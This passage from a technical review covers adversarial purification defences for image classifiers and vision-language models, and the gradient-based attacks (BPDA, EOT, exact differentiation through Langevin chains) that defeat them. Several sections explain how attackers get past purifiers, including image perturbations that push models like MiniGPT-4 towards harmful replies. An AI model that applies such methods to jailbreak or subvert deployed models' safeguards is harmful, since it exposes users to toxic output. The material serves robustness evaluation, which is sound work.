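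Factors of 0.9 and 1.1 are large for one Langevin step, but factors of 0.9965 and 1.0032 have the same effect over 1,500 steps. In a real chain the curvature also changes, so a gap doesn't keep growing at a constant rate.

An exact gradient isn't necessarily useful. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) finds that, in many kinds of repeated computation, these products can diverge when some eigenvalues of the factors exceed one, and that the system may then be chaotic. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a very large gradient from a single chain does no harm. But EOT averages over several chains, and if one chain's gradient is a thousand times larger than the others', it dominates the average. Hill and colleagues had measured mild chaos in their purifier, so exact gradients could well have failed against it.

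### Networks with no second derivatives

The energy network in *Stochastic Security* follows a design from *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019). It has five convolutional layers, with an activation function called LeakyReLU after each of the first four, and the fifth layer outputs the energy. Because convolutions compute weighted sums, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant (here 0.05), the energy is piecewise linear. The Hessian is zero within each linear piece, where the slope is constant, and doesn't exist at the boundaries between pieces. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes the same problem for ReLU networks in general, where it causes methods that use second derivatives to measure how a network's inputs interact to fail.

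With a zero Hessian, every factor in the product is $I$, so the exact gradient equals the BPDA gradient. An evaluator could spend days differentiating through 1,500 steps of this network, get the same accuracy as with BPDA, and wrongly conclude that the purifier had passed a stricter test.

The zero derivative is correct, but it describes only changes too small to cross a crease. For example, a noiseless purifier might move a pixel up one level if its value is below 100 and down one level if it is above. Two chains at 90 and 92 move to 91 and 93, so their gap stays at 2, but chains at 99 and 101 both move to 100, and the gap disappears. This purifier narrows gaps only across the crease at 100. Its derivative is 1 everywhere else, which wrongly suggests that any perturbation passes through unchanged.

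Averaging over more noise draws doesn't solve this. EOT relies on the gradient of an average being equal to the average of the gradients, which can fail when the output jumps as the input changes. A chain on a piecewise-linear energy jumps whenever one of its images crosses a crease. The average of many exact gradients then converges, but generally not to the gradient of the average loss. The growth in Hill and colleagues' chaos measurement must also have come from chains on opposite sides of a crease, because the derivatives alone would give a Lyapunov exponent of exactly zero.

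Some purifiers avoid the problem. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual inputs, notes that a piecewise-linear network keeps some curvature if it ends in a smooth function such as softmax. The JEM energy from 2019 ends in a smooth function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but the network in *Stochastic Security* ends in a plain convolution. Diffusion purifiers and the ten-step score purifier also avoid the problem, because their networks return the score directly and differentiating a step takes only first derivatives of the network.

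### A default setting with the same effect

A software default can remove the Hessian term even when the energy is smooth. Wesego and Rooshenas describe how this happens in PyTorch, the library most researchers in this field use. At each step, the purifier computes the gradient of its energy or some other objective. By default, PyTorch returns that gradient without recording how it depends on the image. The purifier still works normally, since it only needs the gradient's values. But when the attacker differentiates through the chain, PyTorch treats every energy gradient as a constant, so each factor becomes $I$ and the attack turns into BPDA without any warning. Computing the inner gradient with the option `create_graph=True` fixes this. EOT does not, because every run it averages is missing the same term.

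Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the published test of CLIPure, a purifier that optimises the image's representation in CLIP. The published robust accuracy of its two versions on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, was 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing term.

An evaluator can check for both problems by comparing the end-to-end gradient with the classifier's gradient at the purified image. If the two are identical after a long chain of plain Langevin steps, the attack is using no information about the purifier's slopes, because of either the network or the software.

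Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, adds noise to the image at two or three levels at each step and denoises each copy. The copy with the most noise gives the broad structure, the one with the least gives fine detail, and TARO moves the image towards a weighted combination. Their main test used a 20-step PGD attack with a one-step approximation to the gradient of the whole trajectory. Under this attack, the two-level version had a robust accuracy of 88.27%, compared with 64.96% for Score-Opt, an older optimisation-based purifier.

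A second test, on 128 images, used AutoAttack with EOT and gradients through the full trajectory. TARO's accuracy was 71.09% and Score-Opt's was 74.22%, so TARO no longer had its 23-point lead. A version of TARO with an extra network trained on adversarial perturbations reached 87.50%. These figures are hard to compare with those from the main test because the attack changed. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against Score-Opt, and it had also overestimated DiffPure's accuracy. PGD with EOT and full gradients might therefore reduce all three figures further.

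### The attack on 1,500 steps

To give the energy a usable Hessian, Du and colleagues replaced LeakyReLU with

$$s(u)=(1-a)\,u+a\sqrt{u^2+e^2}-ae,\qquad a=0.49,\quad e=0.01 .$$

Away from zero this is nearly the same function, with a slope close to 1 for positive inputs and 0.02 for negative ones. Near zero the slope changes gradually instead of jumping, rising from 0.16 at $u=-0.01$ to 0.86 at $u=0.01$. They trained a new energy network of the same structure with this function.

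The non-zero second derivative is a more convincing reason for the change than the second one they offer, which is that LeakyReLU shrinks gradients. A gradient that passes through five LeakyReLU layers on the negative side shrinks to $0.05^5$, or about three ten-millionths of its size, but the new function has an even smaller slope on that side, so it would shrink such gradients more.

The test used 510 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and a classifier with 95.1% accuracy on them. The attacker ran 100 steps of PGD, averaging the exact gradient over 20 noise draws at each step, and used gradient checkpointing to save memory. Du and colleagues then purified each final attacked image 50 times with fresh noise and averaged the classifier's scores. They also ran BPDA with the same number of noise draws. The table gives accuracy in percent.

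| Purifier | Budget | Clean | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin, smooth energy | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 |
| Langevin, smooth energy | 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | 84.51 | 73.13 | 41.76 |
| DiffPure | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
| DiffPure | 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | 94.62 | 89.80 | 77.65 |
| Discrete diffusion | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
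| Discrete diffusion | 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | 89.81 | 85.10 | 68.23 |

With Langevin purification, the classifier correctly labelled 431 of the 510 images when they were clean, 254 when they were attacked with BPDA and 31 when they were attacked with exact gradients. Both attacks used the same network, images, budget and number of noise draws, so the gradient is by far the most likely cause of the difference. Chaos in the Langevin chain didn't prevent the exact-gradient attack, at least in this network, since the gradients remained useful through 1,500 steps. Accuracy under Auto-PGD was also 6.08% (31 of 510).

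BPDA had overestimated the $\ell_\infty$ accuracy of all three purifiers by 41 to 44 points. With exact gradients, accuracy was still above one third for the two diffusion purifiers but almost zero for the Langevin purifier, far below the 45.8% of standard adversarial training. Under the smaller $\ell_2$ budget, the Langevin purifier's accuracy was 42%, which was 26 points below the weaker diffusion purifier.

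Defense designers still test with the identity approximation. *PurSAMERE* (2026), published three months earlier, describes a new score-based purifier and reports 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA, compared with 39.16% for the best previous result. The attacker in this test knows even the random seed, so it does not need to average over randomness. The paper acknowledges that the gradient is approximate and tries to make up for this with more attack steps, up to 200. In the two-pixel example, extra steps would keep pushing the second pixel in the wrong direction.

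### The cost

Attacking one image takes 3 million forward Langevin steps (100 attack steps × 20 draws × 1,500 Langevin steps per draw), each of which the attacker must then recompute and differentiate. On workstations with 12-gigabyte graphics cards, one experiment on 510 images took 4.5 days for the Langevin purifier and nine days for DiffPure.

On a 16-gigabyte card, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 Langevin steps, even for a single image. With checkpointing, memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps. Checkpointing roughly doubled the running time, more than the one-third increase expected from counting network passes. Du and colleagues also moved every saved image to the computer's main memory and back, which may account for some of the difference.

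Before running the attack, they compared checkpointed gradients with ordinary ones on chains short enough to store in full, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million. This check catches coding errors in the checkpointing, but it would not reveal a zero Hessian, because both methods would return the same uninformative gradient.

### Why the number of copies changes the score

Averaging over 50 purified copies instead of using one raised the Langevin purifier's clean accuracy from 75.88% to 84.51%. It also raised accuracy under BPDA from 44.14% to 49.80%, but lowered accuracy under exact gradients from 8.43% to 6.08%.

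Averaging makes the more common outcome more certain. Suppose an attacked image gets the right label on 60% of runs. A majority vote over 50 copies is then right about 90% of the time. If only 40% of runs give the right label, the majority is right just 6% of the time. Du and colleagues average scores instead of counting votes, but the effect is similar. More copies therefore help the defender when the attack is weak enough that most images still get the right label on more than half of runs, and help the attacker when the attack is strong.

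More copies also make the result more repeatable. In three trials of DiffPure on the same 60 images, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one copy, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50 copies. The choice of attacked image also matters. Du and colleagues used the last image of each PGD attack rather than the first misclassified one. In one example they show, the loss was much lower at the first misclassified image than later in the attack.

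### The same attack on diffusion purifiers

On DiffPure, the exact attack confirmed what attacks with better gradients had found since 2023. Du and colleagues also ran Lee and Kim's surrogate attack on the 510 images and measured 50.59% robust accuracy, about eight or nine points higher than under their exact attack. The surrogate took four minutes per image, compared with 18 for the exact attack, so it remains a reasonable first test. Robust accuracy under DiffAttack was 61.57% when they averaged 50 copies. They say DiffAttack's code still used the adjoint method for this purifier.

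The adjoint attack barely reduced accuracy, from 93.33% on clean images to 91.67%. In earlier tests, it had reduced accuracy to between 70% and 74%. Du and colleagues report using 100 images, but 91.67% and 93.33% are impossible with 100 images and would fit 60. This result matters little because the earlier tests had already shown that the adjoint gradients were poor.

They attacked DiffPure on 100 ImageNet photographs at 4/255, with 50 attack steps. Accuracy was 22% with one classifier and 34% with a larger one. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39% for the same two classifiers, but on different images.

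Another experiment tested discrete diffusion purifiers trained on datasets other than CIFAR-10. One was trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with images from ImageNet. Under BPDA, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.33%, 33 points lower than that of the purifier trained on CIFAR-10. Under exact gradients, its accuracy was 37.89%, about two points higher than that of the CIFAR-10 purifier. BPDA therefore greatly exaggerated the importance of the choice between these training sets. The choice does matter when the images are very different, as a purifier trained on food images had an accuracy of only 7.65% under exact gradients.

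### Is the original purifier just as weak?

The 6.08% is for the retrained network. For the original LeakyReLU network, Du and colleagues report only its accuracy under BPDA, which was 53.50%. That is close to the published figure, but it comes from the same kind of test the network had passed in 2020. They list non-smooth activations as future work.

The original is probably weak too. The two networks have the same structure, and their activation functions differ noticeably only near zero and in the slope for negative inputs. When Du and colleagues attacked both with BPDA and an adaptive step size, accuracy was 55.10% for the smooth network and 53.50% for the original. Clean accuracy was 84.51% and 81.12%, respectively. Two purifiers that perform so similarly in these tests are unlikely to differ by more than 40 points against a strong attack. Still, they have different weights, and a perturbation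 that exploits the curvature of one might not work on the other. The exact-gradient evidence on Langevin purifiers also comes from a single study, with one chain length and one dataset.

An author of the original defence appears to have worked on the attack. Mitch Hill is the first author of *Stochastic Security*, and Mitchel Hill of InnoPeak Technology is a co-author of the 2026 paper. *Learning Probabilistic Models from Generator Latent Spaces with Hat EBM* (Hill, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2022) lists an InnoPeak e-mail address for Mitch Hill, and its code is under the same GitHub account as the 2020 defence. If they are the same person, a badly configured purifier is a less likely explanation for the low accuracy, and there is little reason to suspect that the team wanted the defence to fail.

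The easiest way to learn more would be a transfer test, which would run the original purifier on the attacked images that Du and colleagues saved. At the 27 seconds per image that they report for validation, all 510 would take less than four hours. If most of the images fooled the original, its robust accuracy would be low, whatever its own gradients looked like. If few did, the result would be hard to interpret, because perturbations made for one network often fail on another for reasons unrelated to robustness, as Uesato and colleagues warn about transfer attacks in general.

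A closer match would keep the original weights. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues faced the same obstacle in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), when they tried to alter the heat maps that show which pixels a classifier relies on. Those maps depend on first derivatives, so attacking them requires second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network. The team replaced ReLU with a smooth function to compute the attack, and the resulting image also worked on the unmodified network.

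An attacker could treat the Langevin purifier in the same way, using the LeakyReLU chain for the forward pass and a smooth copy with identical weights for the backward pass. Setting $a=0.475$ in the formula above would reproduce the original slope of 0.05 for negative inputs. This would still be BPDA, but with a much better substitute than the identity. The smoothing width would need tuning. If it is too narrow, the Hessian is almost zero except for rare spikes, and if it is too wide, the copy no longer behaves like the original.

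The method in *SmoothHess* (2023) needs no smooth copy. It estimates the curvature of an unchanged ReLU network by sampling gradients at randomly shifted inputs, using an identity called Stein's lemma:

$$H_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla U(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^{\top}\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The shifted inputs fall on different facets, so the average includes the changes of slope at the creases. But each of the 1,500 steps would need many extra gradient evaluations, and errors in the estimates would compound along the chain.

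A gradient-free attack such as SPSA also measures the effect of finite changes, and it needs no derivative of the purifier. Uesato and colleagues used it to break PixelDefend after backpropagation had failed. But it may be too weak against a noisy purifier, as it was against the ten-step score purifier. The attacker could reduce the noise by using the same random draws for both images in each comparison, which the usual rules allow because she is simulating the purifier herself. In a chaotic chain, though, two images gradually drift apart even if they share all their noise.

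Yoon and colleagues used a batch size of 1,280 for SPSA. With that many random patterns and two purifications for each, one SPSA attack step on a 1,500-step chain would take 3.8 million Langevin steps, more than all the forward passes in the exact-gradient attack on one image require.

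## From 2023: purifiers placed in front of vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models that answer in text multiplied from 2023, and researchers soon put purifiers in front of those models too. They tested the purifiers mostly against attackers who did not know a purifier was present. Some also used BPDA, but almost none used the exact-gradient attacks that had already revealed DiffPure's weakness on classifiers.

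### Wrong captions, chosen answers and harmful replies

A model that answers in text can fail in more ways than a classifier. The attacker may want any wrong caption, one particular answer, or a harmful reply that the model would normally refuse to give. All three attacks can use the loss of a sentence $y$, given an image $x$ and a question $q$:

$$L(x,q,y)=-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x,q),$$

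where each $y_i$ is a word or part of a word. To cause any wrong answer, the attacker changes the image to raise the loss of the correct one. To get a particular answer, she lowers the loss of that answer. To get harmful replies, she can lower the loss of typical harmful sentences, and the resulting image may then work with many different requests.

Researchers score captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption's words and short phrases with those in several human captions and gives more weight to rare ones. Good models often score above 100, since CIDEr is not a percentage. For questions about images, the usual score is VQA accuracy, which gives full credit to an answer that at least three of ten people gave and partial credit to one that fewer gave. For harmful replies, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of replies that break a rule or that software rates as toxic.

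Some researchers also use "attack success rate" for the share of answers that change at all, which can make the same attack look stronger. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for an attack on InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model. The attack changed 90% of the answers but lowered VQA accuracy only from 75.95% to 24.88%, since a changed answer can still be right.

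The purifier's randomness is also harder to average out when the output is a caption. Hill and colleagues averaged a classifier's scores over 150 purified copies of each image. To do the same for a caption, a system would have to run the language model on each copy and average the probabilities for every next word.

### Text in the image

A purifier can blur details that a classifier doesn't need but a vision-language model may have to read, such as the number on the front of a bus. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, measured the effect on accuracy by running DiffPure in front of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, DiffPure lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.5% to 67.3%. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture, accuracy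 fell from 37.1% to 20.9%.

An attack at 4/255 reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0% on both sets. With DiffPure, accuracy under the same attack was 66.0% and 22.2%, almost the same as on purified clean images. The purifier removed the effect of the attack but also reduced the model's ability to read by nearly half. However, the attacker had optimised the perturbation against LLaVA alone, without the purifier.

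Zhang and colleagues also object that a diffusion purifier trained on photographs may distort charts and documents. They add that diffusion models usually work at one fixed image size, whereas newer vision-language models accept images of many sizes.

### Teaching the model to tolerate noise

DiffPure-VLM trains the model to cope with the noise that purification leaves behind. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, started from the finding that plain random noise makes several open models less safe. They paired images with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. MiniGPT-4, a 13-billion-parameter model, gave toxic replies to 34.8% of the prompts with a clean image and to 44.1% after they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 levels.

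Optimised perturbations of 16, 32 and 64 levels raised the rate to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. After DiffPure, the rates were 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. They no longer depended on attack strength and matched the rate for random noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that DiffPure turns an adversarial perturbation into something like Gaussian noise.

They support this with histograms of the difference between the purified image and the clean original, which look roughly Gaussian. This is weak evidence, because a histogram doesn't show where each change is in the image, and an adversarial pattern depends on those locations. The matching toxicity rates are better evidence, though only for attacks made without the purifier.

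The defence has two parts:

1. Fine-tune the vision encoder on 4,467 general instructions and 2,000 safety examples. Each training image has a 70% chance of receiving Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. This takes about three hours on one graphics card, because the method trains only small add-on matrices (LoRA) and leaves the original weights alone.
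2. At test time, run DiffPure with a small amount of noise, 50 steps of the diffusion schedule, and pass the result to the fine-tuned model.

On MiniGPT-4 at 32/255, DiffPure alone lowered the toxicity rate from 59.4% to 45.5%. The fine-tuned model without DiffPure gave toxic replies to 53.7% of the prompts under attack. With both fine-tuning and DiffPure, the rate was 13.6%, slightly below the fine-tuned model's 16.0% on clean images. LLaVA-1.5 improved less, since even after fine-tuning it gave toxic replies to 43.6% of the prompts with a clean image, a problem that purifying images can't fix.

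The main experiments don't include an attack through the purifier. They show that fine-tuning alone fails against an optimised attack, so protection against an adaptive attacker would depend heavily on the DiffPure stage.

### Adding noise until the embedding settles

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image. DiffCAP, by Fu and colleagues, tries to find the smallest amount each image needs, using its CLIP embedding, a vector that summarises the image's content.

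1. Compute the embedding of the uploaded image.
2. Add a little noise, corresponding to 0.01 units of diffusion time, and compute the embedding again.
3. If the cosine similarity between the last two embeddings is below 0.96, add more noise and repeat.
4. Once the similarity reaches 0.96, remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model and give the result to the vision-language model.

They set the threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. They added noise to both groups until the similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable, then used the clean group's average score as the threshold.

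DiffCAP's justification is a theorem borrowed from randomised smoothing. If a clean image keeps its label under random noise by a clear margin, enough noise also restores that label for an attacked version of the image. However, the theorem assumes this margin holds at every noise level, including the last, where the image keeps less than 1% of its contrast. It also concerns CLIP's most likely label for the noisy image, not the text a language model writes after denoising. DiffCAP stops when the embedding looks stable, without checking that the label has recovered.

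An attack at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score for captions on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, from 115.5 to 3.1. DiffPure raised it to 105.0 and DiffCAP to 116.9. On TextVQA under attack, LLaVA scored 28.9% with DiffCAP, above the 22.2% with DiffPure but well below the undefended model's 37.1% on clean images. DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image and DiffPure 2.3.

DiffCAP also did well against attacks aimed at a specific result. When an attack pushed MiniGPT-4 towards a chosen caption, DiffCAP reduced the similarity between the reply and that caption from 0.763 to 0.435, close to the 0.419 for clean images. In a test with 40 harmful requests, MiniGPT-4 gave replies that broke its rules to 16 with a clean image, 24 with an attacked image and 14 after purification. None of these attacks was adapted to the purifier.

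For an adaptive test, Fu and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255 and used BPDA, approximating all of DiffCAP with the identity. They ran 50 steps on 100 images per dataset and averaged over three noise draws for EOT. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's COCO score fell only from 122.2 to 115.9 under BPDA and to 114.9 when EOT was added. The same BPDA images, though made to attack the defended system, reduced LLaVA's score to 21.9 without the purifier.

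EOT should also help the attacker, but with OpenFlamingo, another open model, the COCO score rose from 79.9 under BPDA to 83.4 with EOT. With only 100 images this could be chance, but it gives little reason to trust the attack. Fu and colleagues attribute the resistance to the stopping rule, which they say interferes with approximate gradients. That describes obfuscated gradients, and on classifiers BPDA had overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 30 points.

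A full-gradient attack on DiffCAP seems to require fairly little compute. Its denoiser takes steps of 0.015, and for most images the diffusion stops before a time of 0.075, so the attacker would usually need to differentiate through five steps or fewer. She could hold the stopping time fixed while computing each gradient. She might also target the stopping rule by looking for a perturbation that makes the image's embedding settle early, so that the image receives little noise. For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum diffusion time of 0.04, which limits attacks on the stopping rule but requires the defender to guess how strong the attack will be. An attack through DiffCAP's own steps followed in 2026.

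### Moving the image by its attention

F3 relies on the language model's attention rather than a diffusion model. Attention weights determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next word. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack changes these weights and that adding random noise to the attacked image partly restores them, though the answer usually stays wrong.

1. Add uniform random noise of up to 16 levels to the uploaded image $x'$, giving $x^R$.
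2. Run the model on both images and record the attention weights $A$ that it gives to the image when producing the first word of its answer.
3. Compute the gradient of the difference, $g=\nabla_{x'}\|A(x')-A(x^R)\|_2$.
4. Move every colour value against the sign of its gradient:

$$x^p=x'-\beta\,m\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

where $\beta$ is 32 levels in the strongest setting and $m$, between 0 and 1, varies from value to value. The result looks noisier than the uploaded image.

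F3 has the form of a single descent step that uses a difference in attention instead of an energy. On InstructBLIP, it raised VQA accuracy under an ordinary attack from 24.88% to 54.74%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.95% to 63.26%. In a direct comparison under attack, F3 reached 52.52% accuracy and DiffPure reached 61.64%. F3 took about four times as long as the model alone, and DiffPure took about 50 times as long.

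The experiments leave some doubt about why F3 works. An earlier version scored 46.15% when Zhang and colleagues used the noisy image's attention as the target, and 45.89% when they used the attention of the true clean image, which a real defender wouldn't have. If F3 worked by restoring clean attention, the clean image's attention should have scored higher.

They also credit the final version's gains to finer control over the size of each change. But with a limit of 8 levels, the average change is 7.64, so nearly every value moves almost the full distance. The earlier version drew its step size at random and moved values half as far on average. With twice the limit, it did about as well as the final version (46.15% at 32 levels, compared with 45.39% at 16), so the gains may come from bigger changes rather than finer control.

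Zhang and colleagues tested F3 adaptively with the version of AutoAttack for random defences, using ten draws per gradient. LLaVA-1.5 kept 60.23% accuracy, compared with 54.92% against an attack that ignored F3. The higher figure doesn't show that F3 resists adaptive attacks better, because the adaptive attack had half the perturbation budget (8/255 instead of 16/255) and only 20 steps.

The paper does not say how the attack's gradients passed through F3. The purification step itself contains a gradient, so PyTorch's default setting would drop part of the derivative without warning, as it did for CLIPure. Even exact differentiation would miss much of the purifier's behaviour, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump. PixelDefend and the LeakyReLU energy network have the same problem. An attacker would need to replace the sign function with a smooth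 substitute.

### Learning from attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model has never seen an attack. CoDefend, which Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe in *CODEFEND*, trains on pairs of attacked and clean images instead. Its purifier is a fine-tuned version of InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,E(x_{\text{adv}}),\,c)\big\|^2 .$$

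Here $z_t$ is a compressed version of the clean image with noise $\varepsilon$ added, $E(x_{\text{adv}})$ is the compressed attacked image, and $c$ is an instruction to remove adversarial noise and keep the details. The network learns to reconstruct the clean image given the attacked one. CoDefend then uses a second language model to write a short prefix for the user's question, meant to steer the protected model towards a correct answer.

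Access to the uploaded image helps a purifier preserve its content. On clean images, DiffPure lowered the quality score of LLaVA's captions by 16.5%, while CoDefend's purifier lowered it by 4.4%. When Zhu and colleagues trained CoDefend's purifier on one attack and tested it on another, it raised the accuracy of BLIP, an older model, from 53.54% to 88.98%, while DiffPure raised it to 74.80%.

The gains were smaller against two attacks that only tried to make the answer wrong. Against one of them, the purifier raised BLIP's accuracy from 61.83% to 64.12%, but adding the prefix lowered it to 56.49%, which is worse than no defence. CoDefend and DiffPure both reduced the success rate of the targeted attacks to 0%.

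None of the attacks in these tests were designed to account for the purifier. An adaptive test is especially important here because CoDefend conditions each denoising step on the uploaded image. Similar guidance made the purifier that Lee and Kim tested much easier to attack with better gradients. A network that copies detail from the uploaded image may also copy a perturbation designed to look like detail.

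### Purifying the embedding

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) changes an image's CLIP embedding rather than its pixels. It takes ten gradient steps towards embeddings that are more likely according to one of two measures. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings, while CLIPure-Cos uses the cosine similarity to the embedding of "a photo of a.", a caption with the object left out.

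Wesego and Rooshenas had reduced the accuracy of both versions of CLIPure to 0.0% by restoring a derivative that the original test had left out. The revised CLIPure paper attributes its high scores to this omission and adds new tests. One is Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to a wrong label. CLIPure-Cos kept only 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the first trials.

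The revised paper also explains how CLIPure-Cos could keep its clean accuracy while giving no protection. The gradient of a cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the vector it updates. With a step size of 30, far longer than the vector, the first step rotates the embedding by nearly 90 degrees and the next rotates it back. After ten steps, an even number, the embedding points almost in its original direction, so the purifier has almost no effect. Average clean accuracy over 13 datasets was 73.45% with it and 73.48% without, and accuracy under Square Attack was 3.56% and 3.61%, respectively.

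CLIPure-Diff averaged about 60% accuracy under Square Attack but had only 0.1% under BPDA. On CIFAR-10, it had scored 94.6% in the original BPDA test. CLIPure-Diff's random draws probably hampered Square Attack, much as noise may have made SPSA ineffective against the ten-step score purifier.

The revised comparison also includes two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, which score below 5%. Their clean accuracy exactly matches that of CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets, although adversarial training lowered it by more than ten points in the original paper. The test may have loaded ordinary CLIP weights by mistake, in which case the scores are not evidence about adversarial training.

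All of these tests used CLIP as a classifier. When Fu and colleagues added CLIPure to LLaVA, LLaVA's COCO caption score under attack was 3.4, compared with 3.1 without a defence. They suggest that the gain was small because CLIPure changes only one summary vector, whereas LLaVA generates captions from the vectors for individual patches.

### A benchmark of defences that run at test time

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, November 2026) contains the largest comparison and proposes a defence that uses no generative model. It reports that shifting an attacked image sideways by three pixels, with the cut-off edge wrapped round to the other side, often restored LLaVA's correct answer, while a 14-pixel shift helped much less. LLaVA's encoder divides the image into patches 14 pixels wide, so a 14-pixel shift leaves each piece of the perturbation in the same position within a patch, and the perturbation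 evidently depends on that alignment.

SmoothShift applies one of three smoothing filters, chosen at random, then a random shift, rotation or change of scale. Chen and colleagues compared it with eleven other test-time defences on LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, using attacks crafted against the undefended model. The table gives TextVQA accuracy in percent on clean images, then under attack at 4/255.

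| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.61 / 10.92 | 71.10 / 4.36 | 76.47 / 18.28 |
| F3 | 31.58 / 21.20 | 36.94 / 22.26 | 51.86 / 33.72 |
| Total variation minimisation | 46.32 / 33.60 | 68.38 / 50.34 | 75.73 / 52.88 |
| SmoothShift | 45.78 / 42.42 | 66.88 / 56.16 | 74.89 / 67.20 |

SmoothShift had the highest accuracy under attack on all three models. F3 cut Qwen3.5's clean accuracy by almost half, so it harmed the reading of small text much more than expected from its effect on general questions.

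Total variation minimisation, which smooths an image by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels, came second on the two newer models. It belongs to a set of image transformations that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2018, reducing the defended classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. Its high place in 2026 shows that a ranking under attacks that don't account for the defence reveals little about security. The benchmark also includes no diffusion purifier, and its scores aren't comparable with those for DiffCAP because the two teams measured different accuracies even for the undefended LLaVA.

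Chen and colleagues ran a fairly strong adaptive attack on SmoothShift itself. They computed exact gradients through almost all of the defence and used BPDA only for one filter, which makes a discrete choice of which neighbouring pixels to average. For EOT, they averaged over several random configurations at each step. They report that this attack "partially circumvents" SmoothShift on TextVQA and that more random draws generally made it stronger. Accuracy stayed above that of undefended LLaVA, but that was only 10.92% at 4/255.

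### Which attackers these defences faced

The scores in this table use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The third column gives the score of the model without a purifier, under an attack on that model alone.

| Method | Test | No purifier | With purifier | Attack on the purified system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure-VLM | Toxic replies, fine-tuned InternVL2, 32/255 | 70.6% | 33.4% | Defence-unaware |
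| DiffCAP | COCO captions, LLaVA-1.5, 4/255 | 3.1 | 116.9 | Defence-unaware |
| DiffCAP | COCO captions, LLaVA-1.5, 8/255 | 11.3 | 114.9 | BPDA with EOT |
| F3 | VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5, 16/255 | 17.19% | 54.92% | Defence-unaware |
| F3 | VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5, 8/255 | Not given | 60.23% | AutoAttack with EOT, gradient method not stated |
| CoDefend, with prefix | Questions, BLIP-2 | 31.25% | 65.63% | Defence-unaware |
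| CLIPure, both versions | CIFAR-10 labels, CLIP, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Full gradient |
| SmoothShift | TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5, 4/255 | 10.92% | 42.42% | Defence-unaware |

Of the learned purifiers in the table, only CLIPure was tested with a full-gradient attack, and CLIP was acting as a classifier in that test. The evidence for DiffPure-VLM and CoDefend covers only attackers who don't know that the purifier exists.

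None of these papers puts a noisy Langevin chain in front of a model that writes text. The closest is ET3, an energy-descent purifier in the SmoothShift benchmark. Fu and colleagues mention Langevin dynamics when they explain why DiffCAP reduces hallucinations, but DiffCAP is a diffusion purifier. The comparison tables in *CLIPure* list the 1,500-step Langevin purifier and the ten-step score purifier, but only with their original results for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

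Running time alone would not rule out such a test. If the running time reported in *Stochastic Security* grows in proportion to the number of pixels, one 1,500-step chain on a 224 × 224 image would take about six seconds on the same hardware, compared with 2.3 seconds for DiffPure in the DiffCAP experiments. Averaging over 150 chains would take 16 minutes. It would be harder to train an energy function whose long chains stay realistic on large and varied photographs, which was already difficult for CIFAR-10. Until someone does this, the collapse of the Langevin purifier to 6% under exact gradients has been shown only for small images and a classifier, and its relevance to vision-language models can only be inferred by analogy with energy descent and diffusion.

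## 2026: energy descent in front of LLaVA and its test by a defence-aware attack

ET3 (Energy-Guided Test-Time Transformation) is in effect a Langevin purifier without noise, cut down to one or two steps. In *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026) put it in front of LLaVA and tested it with an attack that took the defence into account. The attack removed most of the benefit when LLaVA used its ordinary vision encoder. With an encoder trained to resist attacks, most of the benefit remained, but the attack used approximate gradients even though exact ones look feasible to compute for so short a chain.

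### An energy made from labels

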